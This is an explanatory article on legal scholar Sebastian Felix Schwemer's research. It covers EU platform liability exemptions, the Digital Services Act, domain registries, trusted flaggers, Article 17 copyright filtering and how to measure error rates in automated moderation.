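# Sebastian Felix Schwemer on EU platform regulation, automated moderation and the AI Act

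## Schwemer's career and the EU laws he writes about

Sebastian Felix Schwemer is a legal scholar who works on the European Union's rules for online platforms, automated content moderation and artificial intelligence. He is Professor of Law and Technology at BI Norwegian Business School and spent most of his career at the University of Copenhagen. His Copenhagen staff page lists his area of work as "Regulation of & by technology", which covers both the law that governs technical systems and technical systems that apply the law to people.

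When a video platform's software blocks an upload because the soundtrack matches a protected song, it has in effect decided a legal question, whether the use infringes copyright. No judge has looked at the video, and often no employee has either. Platforms make such decisions constantly as part of content moderation, the work of detecting and acting on material that is illegal or breaks a service's terms. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Ida Koivisto call this "large-scale AI-based micro-legal decision-making". They point out that law has relied on human labour since the Code of Hammurabi, such as judges ruling on cases and civil servants granting benefits, and that machines now support or replace those people. Most of Schwemer's work, from domain names to software for courts, concerns who is accountable when a private company or an automated system makes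 what is in effect a legal decision.

### Career

Schwemer earned a law degree in Munich in 2010, a master's degree in Copenhagen in 2012 and a Copenhagen doctorate in 2016, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Sebastian Felix Schwemer*. His doctorate was on the licensing of online streaming. Because copyright is territorial, a service that wants to reach all of Europe has to deal with licences written country by country. According to an early University of Copenhagen profile, the project found that new EU legislation and competition cases had together softened the effects of territorial licences, but that cross-border access needed more coherent measures. Cambridge University Press published the book version, *Licensing and access to content in the European Union*, in 2019.

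From 2017 to 2019 he held a postdoctoral post shared between the university and the Danish Internet Forum (DIFO), the organisation behind the .dk domain. The project examined what a domain registry, the body that administers all names under a top-level domain such as .dk, could do against online crime. DIFO's *New research project examines the fight against internet crime* gives the sale of illegal medicine and counterfeit goods as examples, and names privacy and freedom of speech as competing concerns. DIFO, which had a stake in the findings, funded the work jointly with the public Innovation Fund Denmark. This is relevant to Schwemer's argument that registries deserve protection from liability.

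He became associate professor at Copenhagen's Centre for Information and Innovation Law in 2020 and directed the centre from 2022 to 2024. He also held an adjunct post at the University of Oslo from 2020 to 2024. He moved to BI as professor in 2025 and co-directs its Nordic Centre for Internet and Society. He is now on leave from his Copenhagen post.

Alongside his academic posts, Schwemer has advised national lawmakers and the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. In 2020 he wrote a legal analysis for the Commission with Tobias Mahler and Håkon Styri on non-hosting intermediaries, services such as access providers that do not store users' content. The University of Milan's *Sebastian Schwemer* connects his advice that year to the revision of the EU's e-commerce rules that led to the Digital Services Act. He has therefore advised on platform law as well as commented on it. In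 2026 he and nine co-authors wrote a submission on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package for simplifying the EU's digital laws.

### The three liability exemptions

The oldest of the platform laws he writes about is the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which dealt with intermediary services, meaning services that carry, cache or store other people's information. The directive supplied liability exemptions, rules that shield an intermediary as long as it meets set conditions. As Busch explains in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, it did not define when an internet company is liable for what its users do. Liability came from other law, such as national rules on defamation or copyright. A court therefore had to find a basis for liability there first, then check whether an exemption blocked it.

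The directive's text, which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, keeps in its database of laws, contains three exemptions.

| Exemption | What the service does | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Transmits users' information or provides access to a network | The provider does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or choose or alter the information |
| Caching | Keeps temporary copies to make onward transmission more efficient | The provider leaves the information unaltered, follows access and updating rules, and removes its copy promptly on learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered removal |
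| Hosting | Stores information at a user's request | The provider does not know of the illegal content, or removes it promptly once it does |

The rows differ most in how knowledge affects a provider's protection. An internet access provider keeps its exemption even if someone tells it that a subscriber is downloading pirated films, while a host told the same thing has to act or risk losing its exemption. For damages claims, a host also has to act if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. In cases involving Google and eBay, the Court of Justice of the EU added that a provider cannot use the hosting exemption at all if its active role gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Busch contrasts this with the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms immunity, with a few exceptions, whether or not they know about illegal content.

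The hosting rule has the side effect of encouraging hosts to remove doubtful items. A host may become liable for leaving such an item up, but faces no matching risk under the exemption for removing a lawful one.

Courts and authorities could still order any intermediary to end or prevent an infringement, even when an exemption applied. Member states could not impose a general obligation on providers to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for illegal activity.

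The directive contained no common rules on how to complain about illegal content or how a host should reply. It left member states free to write their own, and several did. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for instance, gave social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful content. Busch counts this growing patchwork of national rules among the main reasons the Commission set out to reform the system.

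### The Digital Services Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020. Parliament and Council adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The DSA is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without member states having to write it into national law as they would a directive.

The legislature kept the three exemptions almost word for word, along with the ban on general monitoring duties. It also settled an old worry that a provider that voluntarily searches for illegal content might gain knowledge that makes it lose its exemption. Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), voluntary investigations carried out diligently and in good faith do not by themselves remove the protection. This provision matters a good deal for automation because platforms search mainly with software.

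The larger change is the addition of procedural and transparency duties alongside the exemptions. Every host must offer an easy way to report illegal content. A report gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which removes some of the pressure on hosts in hard cases. A host that removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account must generally tell the affected user why and whether it used automated means. Intermediaries above a minimum size must publish yearly reports on their moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools.

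Online platforms, the hosts that also spread users' content to the public, must run an internal complaints system. Keller and Barata write in *Digital Services Act* that platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits, and that the maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue.

The exemptions determine whether a company can be held liable for a user's illegal post, while these duties cover how it treats the people on either side of a moderation decision. A company can therefore breach the duties without losing its exemption, and it can lose the exemption even if it follows every procedure.

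### Copyright, AI and automated decisions

Copyright has had a separate regime since Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive. Article 17 covers content-sharing platforms, whose main purpose is to give the public access to large amounts of protected material that users upload, and which organise and promote that material for profit. YouTube is the standard example. Under Article 17, the platform as well as the uploader makes the work available to the public, so the platform needs the rightholder's permission and cannot rely on the hosting exemption. Without a licence, it is liable unless it meets conditions that include making efforts to keep works that rightholders have identified off the service. The DSA left this regime in place, because under Article 2(4) the DSA is "without prejudice" to EU copyright law. The same platform keeps the ordinary hosting exemption for everything other than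 copyright.

The AI Act of 2024 comes from a different tradition, that of product-safety law. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, describe it as a law on market access for AI systems. EU product-safety law lets a manufacturer sell a machine or a toy only if it meets certain requirements, and authorities can take dangerous goods off the market. The AI Act works in much the same way for software. It places duties on providers, which develop or market AI systems, on deployers, which use them professionally, and on importers and distributors. These duties increase with the risk. The Act bans a few practices outright and permits high-risk AI systems only under strict requirements, including human oversight. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes, but many of its rules apply later. An amendment of July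 2026 moved the start of the requirements for the Act's main list of high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

The last of the five laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises, but even then the person keeps certain safeguards, typically including the right to have a human step in. Davis and Schwemer (2023) point out that tools that assist legal decisions often process personal data, so data protection rules help determine whether their use is lawful. Parliament and Council were still negotiating amendments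 to the GDPR as of August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### One video, five laws

Suppose a woman in Copenhagen films her friends dancing to a hit song and uploads the clip to a large video platform. Copyright law determines whether she has infringed, which depends, for instance, on whether a licence or an exception such as parody covers the use. The five laws concern the other parties involved.

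Her internet provider is a mere conduit for the file. It is not liable for the song and has no duty to check for it. A network company that keeps temporary copies of the clip near viewers can rely on the caching exemption, provided it deletes them once it learns that the platform has taken the original down.

The platform's position is more complicated because two liability regimes apply to the same clip. For the song, Article 17 applies, and the platform needs a licence or has to meet the conditions. If one of the friends shouts something defamatory over the music, the platform's liability for that remark falls under the DSA's hosting exemption instead. If the platform removes the clip, the DSA's duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply, except where copyright law has its own rule. It is hard to say exactly where copyright law displaces the DSA, and Schwemer and João Pedro Quintais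 wrote an article on the question in 2022.

If the software that recognised the song counts as an AI system under the AI Act, the company that built it is a provider and the platform using it is a deployer. A platform that built its own tool may be both. The practical consequences are modest. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Act's main high-risk list covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Copyright filtering is one of the most common forms of automated legal decision, but it is not on that list, so the Act's strictest requirements don't apply to it.

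One blocked dance video probably does not affect the uploader significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. She would have a much better argument if software alone closed an account from which she earns her living.

That leaves the registry that administers the platform's domain name. It doesn't store or transmit the clip, but it could make the whole site hard to reach by suspending the name. The directive's drafters did not have registries in mind, and Schwemer began his work on intermediaries by studying that gap.

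### How he works

Most of Schwemer's research is close reading of legal texts. He compares a provision with related ones in other laws and asks whom it covers and what it leaves open. The texts were often still drafts when he analysed them. His article with Mahler and Styri on non-hosting intermediaries in the DSA came out in 2021, the year before the EU adopted the law, and his article with Letizia Tomada and Tommaso Pasini on legal AI systems dealt with the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Some of what he criticised changed before adoption, so his claims about a draft need checking against the final law.

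Schwemer does some of his research with computer scientists. Pasini and Anders Søgaard both come from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Schwemer, Søgaard and others built FairLex (2022), a multilingual benchmark for testing how fairly software handles legal texts. Schwemer has also worked with communication scholars on reports about how platforms moderate copyrighted content. *The regulation of abusive activity and content* (2020), his main empirical study as sole author, is based on his reading of the terms of service of 30 European domain registries.

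## Domain registries, network services and trusted notifiers

A domain registry's only real sanction against a website is to stop its domain name from working. It cannot remove individual pages or posts because it does not host the site's content.

Norid (2024), the registry for Norway's .no domain, explained why in a letter to the Norwegian government. When someone types an address ending in .no, a server that often belongs to their internet provider uses the domain name system (DNS) to look up the IP address, the number that identifies the machine holding the site. The top level of the DNS points this server to Norid's name servers. Those point it to the name servers for the site, which supply the number. The browser then contacts the machine directly, so the page never passes through Norid's equipment.

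If the registry suspends a domain name, lookups for it fail worldwide. The name stops working for the whole site and for any email that uses it, even if the complaint concerned one page. The files stay on their server, and anyone who knows the IP address may still be able to reach them.

Schwemer separates abuse "of" the domain name system from abuse "on" it. Abuse of the system is technical, as when criminals use a domain name to control a network of hijacked computers. The name is then part of the attack, so suspending it can end the attack. Abuse on the system concerns what a website contains. *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (Laketić, 2025) cites the .me registry's 2018 suspension of Incels.me, a forum notorious for misogyny. In that case, the name only led people to the content. The line between the two categories is not perfectly sharp, since the industry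 usually counts phishing as technical abuse even though the deception often takes place on a web page.

### What the registries' contracts allow

Anyone who registers a domain name accepts the registry's terms of service, which may let the registry suspend the name without a court order. In his 2020 study, Schwemer read the terms of 30 European country-code registries, last checked in June 2019, and found that 11 mentioned the use of a name or the content behind it. Seven of these used broad wording, such as a ban on "any unlawful purpose", seven listed specific wrongs such as phishing or spreading malware, and three did both. None of the 30 explicitly mentioned websites that infringe copyright or sell counterfeits, though rightholders were pressing registries to act against them.

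The 11 registries administered about 47% of the 61.67 million names in the sample. The .uk, .nl and .eu domains accounted for about 21.7 million of those names. Germany's .de, the largest domain at 16.2 million, had no such clause.

The 47% figure is a poor guide to how many websites are at risk. Many clauses leave it unclear whether "use" includes a website's content. The .eu terms forbid use for any unlawful purpose, yet the registry told Schwemer by email that it never acts on content. He studied only the contracts and has no count of how often registries relied on these clauses. He also left out national legislation, court orders and the terms of registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. Registrars may well be quicker to act, since a 2017 study he cites by Kuerbis, Mehta and Mueller found morality clauses in 59% of registrars' terms.

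Schwemer found some evidence of registries' practice in material they had published. The Dutch registry lets people with a legitimate interest ask it to disable a domain name, but only after they have contacted the uploader, the website manager, the name's holder and the registrar. It acts only if the content is clearly unlawful or criminal, and does nothing if the question needs expert legal opinion. In 2018 it received 35 requests and disabled seven names.

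Denmark's registry had been receiving more and more court orders to seize the domain names of shops selling counterfeits. In 2017 it began to verify the identity of Danish registrants through the login system that banks and government use, and to assess foreign registrants by risk. The share of online shops suspected of infringing intellectual property fell from 6.73% to 0.12%. Schwemer thinks this approach threatens fundamental rights much less than judging content does, because the registry only has to decide whether registration details are correct. False details are themselves a ground for removing the name.

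The drop is large, but the figures come from the registry, and a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the sellers gave up or moved to another domain. Schwemer also acknowledges that the results may be in the interest of DIFO, the .dk organisation that part-funded the study, though he says he had full academic freedom. These are reasons to be more cautious about the Danish success story, but they don't affect the count of clauses, which anyone could repeat from the public terms.

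### Services that fit none of the old exemptions

It was not clear that the e-Commerce Directive protected domain registries as well as it protected hosting companies, even though registries can do little about content. The Directive's liability protections covered conduits, caches and hosts, and a registry that answers lookups is arguably none of these.

*Legal Analysis of the Intermediary Service Providers of Non-hosting Nature* (Schwemer, Mahler and Styri, 2021), a study for the European Commission completed in July 2020, compares services by how close each is to the content and whether it can take proportionate measures against illegal material. Registries do poorly on both criteria. A registry may have a business relationship with the person behind an illegal site, but it neither stores nor carries the material and usually doesn't know about it. The study's example of a disproportionate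 measure, quoted in Schjødt's *The Implementation of the Digital Services Act in Norwegian Law* (2023), is suspending wikipedia.org, which would affect everything on the site.

The three authors found similar gaps for other services. A content delivery network places copies of a customer's site on servers close to its visitors and may also adapt the content, so it is more than a simple cache. Cloud processing changes data for a customer, whereas the hosting exemption covers storing data and the other two exemptions generally require the provider to leave it unaltered. Live-streaming is hard to place because supplying material as it happens differs from storing it. The status of public wifi was also uncertain until the Court of Justice dealt with it in *McFadden*.

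In *Liability exemptions of non-hosting intermediaries*, Schwemer, Mahler and Styri (2021) sorted these gaps into two groups. The first is what they call the "auxiliary network intermediary" function, which helps others communicate without transmitting anything or providing access, as domain name services do. An internet access provider, by contrast, is a "direct" network intermediary, and the mere-conduit exemption fits it well. The second group is the temporary provision and processing of information, which covers much of what content delivery networks and cloud services do.

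They thought the exemptions for conduits and caches still worked well, and advised the Commission to close the gaps in them while keeping the exemptions' conditions and underlying principles. *Reforming the liability of non-hosting intermediaries*, their conference slides (Schwemer, Mahler and Styri, 2020), raises the harder question of what should happen if a service that doesn't host content starts to moderate it, for example by screening sites or accepting reports from trusted notifiers. The case for protecting registries relies on their distance from content, and a registry that reviews websites gives up some of that distance.

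### What the DSA says about registries

Having kept the old exemptions, the legislature dealt with the grey areas in the DSA's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles.

Recital 28 states that providers of the internet's underlying architecture, including "technical auxiliary functions", can benefit from the exemptions if their services qualify as mere conduit, caching or hosting. Its examples include registries and registrars. Recital 29 is more definite, listing registries, registrars and DNS services as generic examples of mere conduit, basic content delivery networks as caching, and cloud computing as hosting. However, it states that each specific service must be classified case by case, based solely on its technical functions. Neither recital mentions live-streaming.

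The binding definition of a mere conduit in Article 3 still requires a service that transmits information from its users or gives access to a network. This wording had caused the doubt about registries, which recital 29 appears to resolve. How far a recital can do so is open to argument. Schjødt relies on rulings that recitals have no binding force and cannot override an article's wording, while Laketić points out that the Court of Justice often uses them to resolve ambiguities.

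Norid commissioned two legal opinions on whether the DSA applied to it. Schjødt concluded in 2023 that it did not. Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Executive Summary of Assessments of the Scope of the DSA* (2024) reached the same conclusion by working through the definitions. The DSA covers only "information society services", which providers normally supply for payment and by transmitting data at a user's individual request. Simonsen Vogt Wiig doubted that Norid met this test, since registrars pay it for registrations and nobody pays for lookups. The firm acknowledged that the payment rule was unclear, because under *McFadden* the person using a service need not be the one paying for it.

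The firm then argued that Norid would not meet the definition of an intermediary in any case. People can get online without Norid, so it does not provide access to a network. On the firm's reading, Norid also does not handle the kind of user information the DSA is about, which must be capable of being illegal or relating to illegal activity. It receives only names, contact details and technical data.

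This last step is open to challenge. A domain name can itself be unlawful, for instance if it copies a trademark. Registering names and answering lookups is the core work of any registry, so if that work never counts, it is hard to see which registries recital 29 was meant to cover. Yet Simonsen Vogt Wiig accepted that other registries might be covered, since their functions and responsibilities vary. The rules could therefore cover one registry but not another that does much the same job in a neighbouring country.

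The DSA's exemptions offer registries protection but come with duties, which gives Norid a reason to argue that the law does not cover it. Norid also needs the protection less than most registries, because Norway's Supreme Court has already said that it does not control the content of websites and that illegal sites are a matter for the police and the courts. Schjødt's warning that the DSA might force Norid to run a notice-and-takedown system looks overstated, because that duty applies only to hosts. As of 2026, the DSA was not yet part of Norwegian law, according to *Internett i Norge* (2026), the annual report of the communications authority, Nkom.

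Laketić sees the recitals as a step towards moderation at the level of internet infrastructure, and notes that the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content expressly excluded DNS providers. But Laketić also acknowledges that the DSA mentions these services only as ones that may qualify for its exemptions. Neither recital requires a registry to suspend a name. Private arrangements have put more pressure on registries than the recitals have.

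### Trusted notifiers

A trusted notifier is an organisation whose reports of illegal content an intermediary handles ahead of those from ordinary users. It may be a public authority, a child-protection hotline, a consumer group or an industry body representing rightholders. The intermediary gives it a privileged channel for reporting, such as a dedicated web portal or a named member of staff, but still makes the final decision, at least formally. YouTube, Meta, Amazon and some domain registries set up such programmes voluntarily.

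The weak point of trusted notifier arrangements is the checking of reports. If an intermediary already trusts the notifier, its staff have little reason to examine each report closely, and the notifier in effect decides which content is removed. According to van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, Schwemer called this risk "rubberstamping". His *Trusted notifiers and the privatization of online enforcement* (2019) was among the first detailed studies of these arrangements.

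Schwemer's main objection concerned safeguards. A public authority acting as notifier remains bound by administrative law, the constitution and human rights, but it is much less clear what rules apply when a private body reports to a private company. European lawmakers had left these parties wide freedom to set their own rules, and little information about existing arrangements was public. He concluded that legislation should provide at least a minimum framework.

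Schwemer was especially worried about domain names, because a trusted notifier scheme at a registry adds a voluntary layer of enforcement, whereas on a platform it extends a notice procedure that already exists in law. The company running the registry has no direct connection to the content and can respond only by disabling the whole domain name.

Public authorities are sometimes less constrained than this contrast suggests. An authority that could not lawfully ban a post can still get it removed by reporting it for breaching the platform's own terms. Israel's High Court held that police requests to platforms are acts of state that need a legal basis, but it found no direct violation of free expression without proof that the platform had given up its own judgement. Even with the requirement of a legal basis, the safeguard depended largely on the platform's review.

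There is also a serious case for trusted notifiers. Appelman and Leerssen report in *On Trusted Flaggers* that supporters see them as a remedy where platforms lack the incentives, expertise or legitimacy to act alone. A trained hotline analyst is likely to recognise child abuse material more reliably than an ordinary user, and a specialist group can speak for minorities whose complaints might otherwise be overlooked. Appelman and Leerssen also record the fear that governments and interest groups gain disproportionate influence.

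Evidence on rubberstamping is thin and mixed. Van de Kerkhof cites an evaluation of Germany's former social network law in which platforms removed 18% of the content that specialist complaint bodies reported, against 14% for individuals, so platforms were not removing whatever those bodies reported. By contrast, Urban and colleagues found in a 2017 study of copyright notices that reports through privileged channels led to removal far more often, frequently without meaningful review. The danger probably depends on the field, and copyright looks like one of the worse ones.

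### Official status under the DSA

Article 22 of the DSA supplied much of the framework that Schwemer had called for, under the name "trusted flagger". The national authority that enforces the DSA awards the status. Applicants must be organisations with expertise in a type of illegal content, independence from platforms, and the ability to report diligently, accurately and objectively. Once one country has accredited a flagger, online platforms across the EU must give its reports priority and process them without undue delay. The status affects only how quickly platforms handle a report, and they still have to decide whether the content is illegal.

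Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on how many notices they sent, what kind of content the notices concerned and what the platforms did. The Commission keeps a public list of these flaggers. If a flagger sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the authority can suspend it and eventually withdraw its status. Users whose posts are removed can use the platform's own complaints system or go to an out-of-court dispute body. These rules address much of Schwemer's complaint about secrecy and unclear safeguards.

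Van de Kerkhof identifies several gaps. Flaggers usually cite their past successful reports as evidence of objectivity, but this proves little if platforms rarely challenge reports. A platform need not tell a user that a trusted flagger reported their post, so the user may never learn whom to hold responsible. Because national laws differ, a Hungarian flagger could report material that is illegal in Hungary but lawful elsewhere, and a careless platform might remove it across the EU. Private schemes may also continue alongside the official one.

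Article 22 applies only to online platforms, so it does not cover a registry that agrees to act on an industry body's reports. Given what Schwemer wrote in 2019, this is the biggest gap, because such arrangements troubled him most. The schemes that the legislature did regulate were already the closest to ordinary legal procedure.

### How the system works in practice

The system started slowly, with 16 trusted flaggers in January 2025. By late that year there were 46, and another ten had joined by the time Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) finished their study, *There is literally zero funding*. They interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations and then held a workshop to check their findings.

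Accreditation took one organisation six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. It came with no funding, and some staff did the flagging on top of their existing jobs. Each platform had its own forms and limits. One participant said Meta accepted only 20 web addresses at a time, and another said a platform sent a link that expired after an hour and allowed ten addresses. Some platforms asked for the same information again and then stopped replying. Heise online, in *Digital Services Act: The Trusted Flagger system still has issues*, reports similar complaints from the consumer advocate Lina Ehrig, who wants EU guidelines to set clear requirements for how providers receive and process reports.

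These flaggers mostly described platforms that were slow, obstructive or unpersuaded, which does not sound like rubberstamping. The exception was an organisation working on consumer and product-related illegality, which reported a very high success rate and said that intellectual property cases were more black and white than political content. That fits the earlier copyright evidence, though a high success rate could mean accurate reports, weak checking or both.

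The interviews can't settle which, because the researchers spoke to flaggers but not to platforms, regulators or people whose posts were removed, and an organisation is unlikely to know how many of its successful reports were wrong. The public record doesn't settle it either. Platforms must send the reasons for their moderation decisions to an EU database, but one participant thought it showed fewer than ten of their organisation's reports, when the organisation had sent several times that number. Another said platforms had answered reports of illegal content by saying that the content didn't break their terms of service. If platforms record removals as breaches of their own terms rather than of the law, the database will understate the flaggers' role.

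Some flaggers now use AI tools that scan platforms and produce lists of possibly illegal content, although several stressed the need for human review. Van de Kerkhof points out that a platform has to tell users about its own automated detection, but not about detection by a flagger's software.

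## Automated copyright moderation and its errors

In 2007, YouTube introduced Content ID, software that compares uploads with a library of protected works. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive in practice obliges large platforms to run similar software. The article contains no explicit duty to filter, but Senftleben (2020) argued in *Institutionalized Algorithmic Enforcement* that platforms could not escape liability without automated filters.

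### How Article 17 works

Article 17 removed the hosting exemption for copyright because the Commission had come to think that the exemption let platforms earn money from music and film without sharing it with the producers. A platform can now be liable for an infringing upload it did not know about. Schwemer (2020), in *Article 17 at the Intersection of EU Copyright Law and Platform Regulation*, called this a "carve-out" from the EU's general rules on intermediaries and thought it had less to do with the substance of copyright than with the market for exploiting protected works.

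Platforms can avoid liability by getting a licence, which also covers users who upload without commercial aims. Senftleben doubted that platforms could get one broad enough. Nobody knows what users will upload, so the licence would ideally cover every work they might choose. Collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many authors, often cover only their own members and a single country.

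A platform without a licence has to meet the conditions in Article 17(4), which the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out in *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022). The platform must show that it made its best efforts to get permission and, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to block works that rightholders had identified in advance. When a rightholder reports an infringing upload, the platform has to remove it promptly and try to prevent it from being uploaded again.

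Small platforms less than three years old have lighter duties under Article 17(6) of the copyright directive. They don't have to block works in advance, but once they pass 5 million monthly visitors they must try to stop removed works from returning.

Article 17 also protects users. Under Article 17(7), cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not lead to the blocking of lawful uploads, and users in every member state can rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Article 17(9) requires a complaints system in which a human reviews decisions to remove or block an upload. Users must also have access to out-of-court settlement and to the courts. Platforms only have to make an effort to block infringing works, but under Article 17(7) they must actually keep lawful uploads available.

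### Will platforms block too much?

Schwemer and Schovsbo (2019), in *What is Left of User Rights*, predicted that these protections would lose much of their value in practice. They started from three Court of Justice rulings that year, *Pelham*, *Funke Medien* and *Spiegel Online*, which made the exceptions the main way copyright law takes account of free expression. A user whose quotation or parody falls outside the exceptions therefore has little else to rely on. Article 17 strengthened the exceptions in law by treating them as user rights, but it also gave platforms a strong reason to let software decide whether they apply.

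Such software can detect that a clip contains a song, but whether the clip parodies the song depends on context and on national and EU case law. If the woman in Copenhagen had dubbed a mocking commentary over the hit song in her dance video, a matching system would still detect the same recording.

Platforms' incentives make this worse. A platform that lets an infringing clip through may owe a record company damages, while Article 17 sets no penalty of its own for blocking a lawful clip. Platforms depend on uploads, so they have commercial reasons not to block too many, but they lose almost nothing by blocking a single parody.

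Schwemer and Schovsbo wrote in December 2019, before member states had to apply Article 17, so they had no data on blocking and based their prediction on incentives. Senftleben was more hopeful. He thought the directive's protection of creative reuse might encourage developers to build filters that detect signs of a user's own contribution as well as matches.

### What the Court decided

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul Article 17 as a breach of free expression. The Court refused in April 2022, but it agreed that the article restricted users' freedom of expression, because platforms in effect had to check uploads in advance and large ones could do so only with automatic tools. The Court attributed this restriction to the legislature, since the restriction followed directly from the liability rules.

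In its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless found the restriction justified because of the safeguards around it. The Court said that a filter that does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with free expression. It also said that the law cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to find the upload unlawful.

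This answers part of Schwemer and Schovsbo's argument, because a platform that leaves a debatable parody online now has a good defence. But their worry about incentives remains. The platform still has to identify debatable uploads, and it does so largely with the same software. The ruling also limits only what the law may require of platforms, so they can still look for infringements voluntarily. Schwemer has since asked whether users could rely on Article 17's exceptions against voluntary blocking, a question the judgment leaves open.

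The Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance recommended that platforms in principle limit automatic blocking to manifestly infringing uploads. It added that restoring lawful uploads afterwards was not enough to satisfy Article 17(7). But it also let rightholders "earmark" particular content. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that a platform that ignored an earmark could be liable even if the upload was not manifestly infringing.

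Communia's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) found that most national legislatures had merely restated the ban on blocking lawful uploads, leaving platforms and courts to work out the details, while a few had added safeguards that apply before an upload is blocked. It is unclear how much these national differences affect users. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions of all kinds from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU.

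The European Commission could not begin its overall assessment of Article 17 before 7 June 2026. By August it was collecting submissions. In one of them, *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), European Pirates complained that member states had implemented filtering inconsistently.

### Where the DSA fills the gaps

In their 2022 article, Quintais and Schwemer asked how the DSA would apply to platforms already covered by Article 17. They argued that it applies wherever Article 17 is silent or leaves member states discretion, and even where Article 17 has its own rule but the DSA's is more precise. Lawyers normally let a specific law displace a general one, which would suggest that copyright platforms could ignore the DSA's rules on moderation, but Quintais and Schwemer thought this too simple.

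For example, Article 17(9) requires platforms to handle complaints without undue delay and with human review, but it does not state how long a user has to complain. The Commission's draft DSA gave users at least six months, and Article 20 of the final law kept this period. On Quintais and Schwemer's reading, the woman in Copenhagen would have at least six months to contest the removal of her video.

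Parliament and Council also strengthened the draft. The final text lets users complain about demotion and lost advertising income as well as removal, and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20 but not from Article 17(9), so a small video platform must still offer its users a complaints procedure for copyright.

Their reading is sensible, but the final DSA doesn't settle what happens when a copyright rule covers the same issue in less detail. A platform could argue that Article 17(9) is a complete complaints regime, to which the DSA adds nothing.

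### Decision quality

Much of the debate about Article 17 concerns procedure. In a 2024 article, Schwemer proposed paying more attention to decision quality, meaning how closely moderation decisions match a correct application of the law. He treats each decision as right or wrong because an upload either infringes copyright or does not, even if only a court can say which.

A moderation decision has four possible outcomes. Removing a pirated song is a true positive, and leaving a lawful parody online is a true negative. Removing the parody is a false positive, and missing the pirated song is a false negative. Schwemer considers both errors harmful to access to culture. A false negative temporarily gives the public access to more works, but he assumes that copyright law already strikes the right balance and that undermining it therefore reduces access in the long run.

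He acknowledges that this assumption leaves a lot out. Someone who thinks copyright law is too strict will not agree that perfect enforcement is the ideal. But the assumption lets him use the model to separate complaints about the law from complaints about how platforms apply it, which people often confuse.

A more serious difficulty is that Schwemer also accepts a platform's own terms as a benchmark, because the law permits platforms to set them. If those terms forbade all use of other people's music, removing a lawful parody would count as a correct decision. Platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to take users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms,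 but it's unclear how far this protects a parody.

### How much error the law allows

EU law does not set a single acceptable error rate. Recital 26 of the DSA, on voluntary searches for illegal content, calls for technology reliable enough to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", but Schwemer notes that it leaves "sufficiently reliable" undefined. Article 15, on yearly moderation reports, sets no maximum error rate either. Neither provision distinguishes between false positives and false negatives.

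Article 17 is much stricter if taken literally. It bans the blocking of lawful uploads, and Article 17(9) adds that the directive "shall in no way affect legitimate uses". Schwemer reads this as allowing only a margin of error very close to zero, which he considers unachievable with or without automation.

Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court in the Polish case, thought a negligible number of false positives would not automatically breach Article 17(7), though error rates should be as low as possible. In his view, platforms should not use the available technology if it could not prevent a significant false-positive rate. The Court did not adopt these remarks. It stressed the "unambiguous wording" of Article 17(7) but also relied on the complaints procedure, which would be pointless if filters never blocked lawful uploads. The Advocate General's standard is more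 workable, though someone would still have to decide what counts as negligible.

### Why one error rate is not enough

Schwemer warns that an overall error rate can be misleading. If bots flood a platform with pirated copies and its filter removes them all, the error rate falls without any improvement for users who make parodies.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copies correctly removed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
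| Parodies flagged by the filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parodies wrongly removed | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong removals as a share of all removals | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| Wrong removals as a share of flagged parodies | 30% | 30% |

Platform A's overall rate looks almost a hundred times better than Platform B's, but if the filter flags someone's parody, they have the same 30% chance of losing it on either platform. A regulator who saw only the overall rate would therefore investigate the wrong thing.

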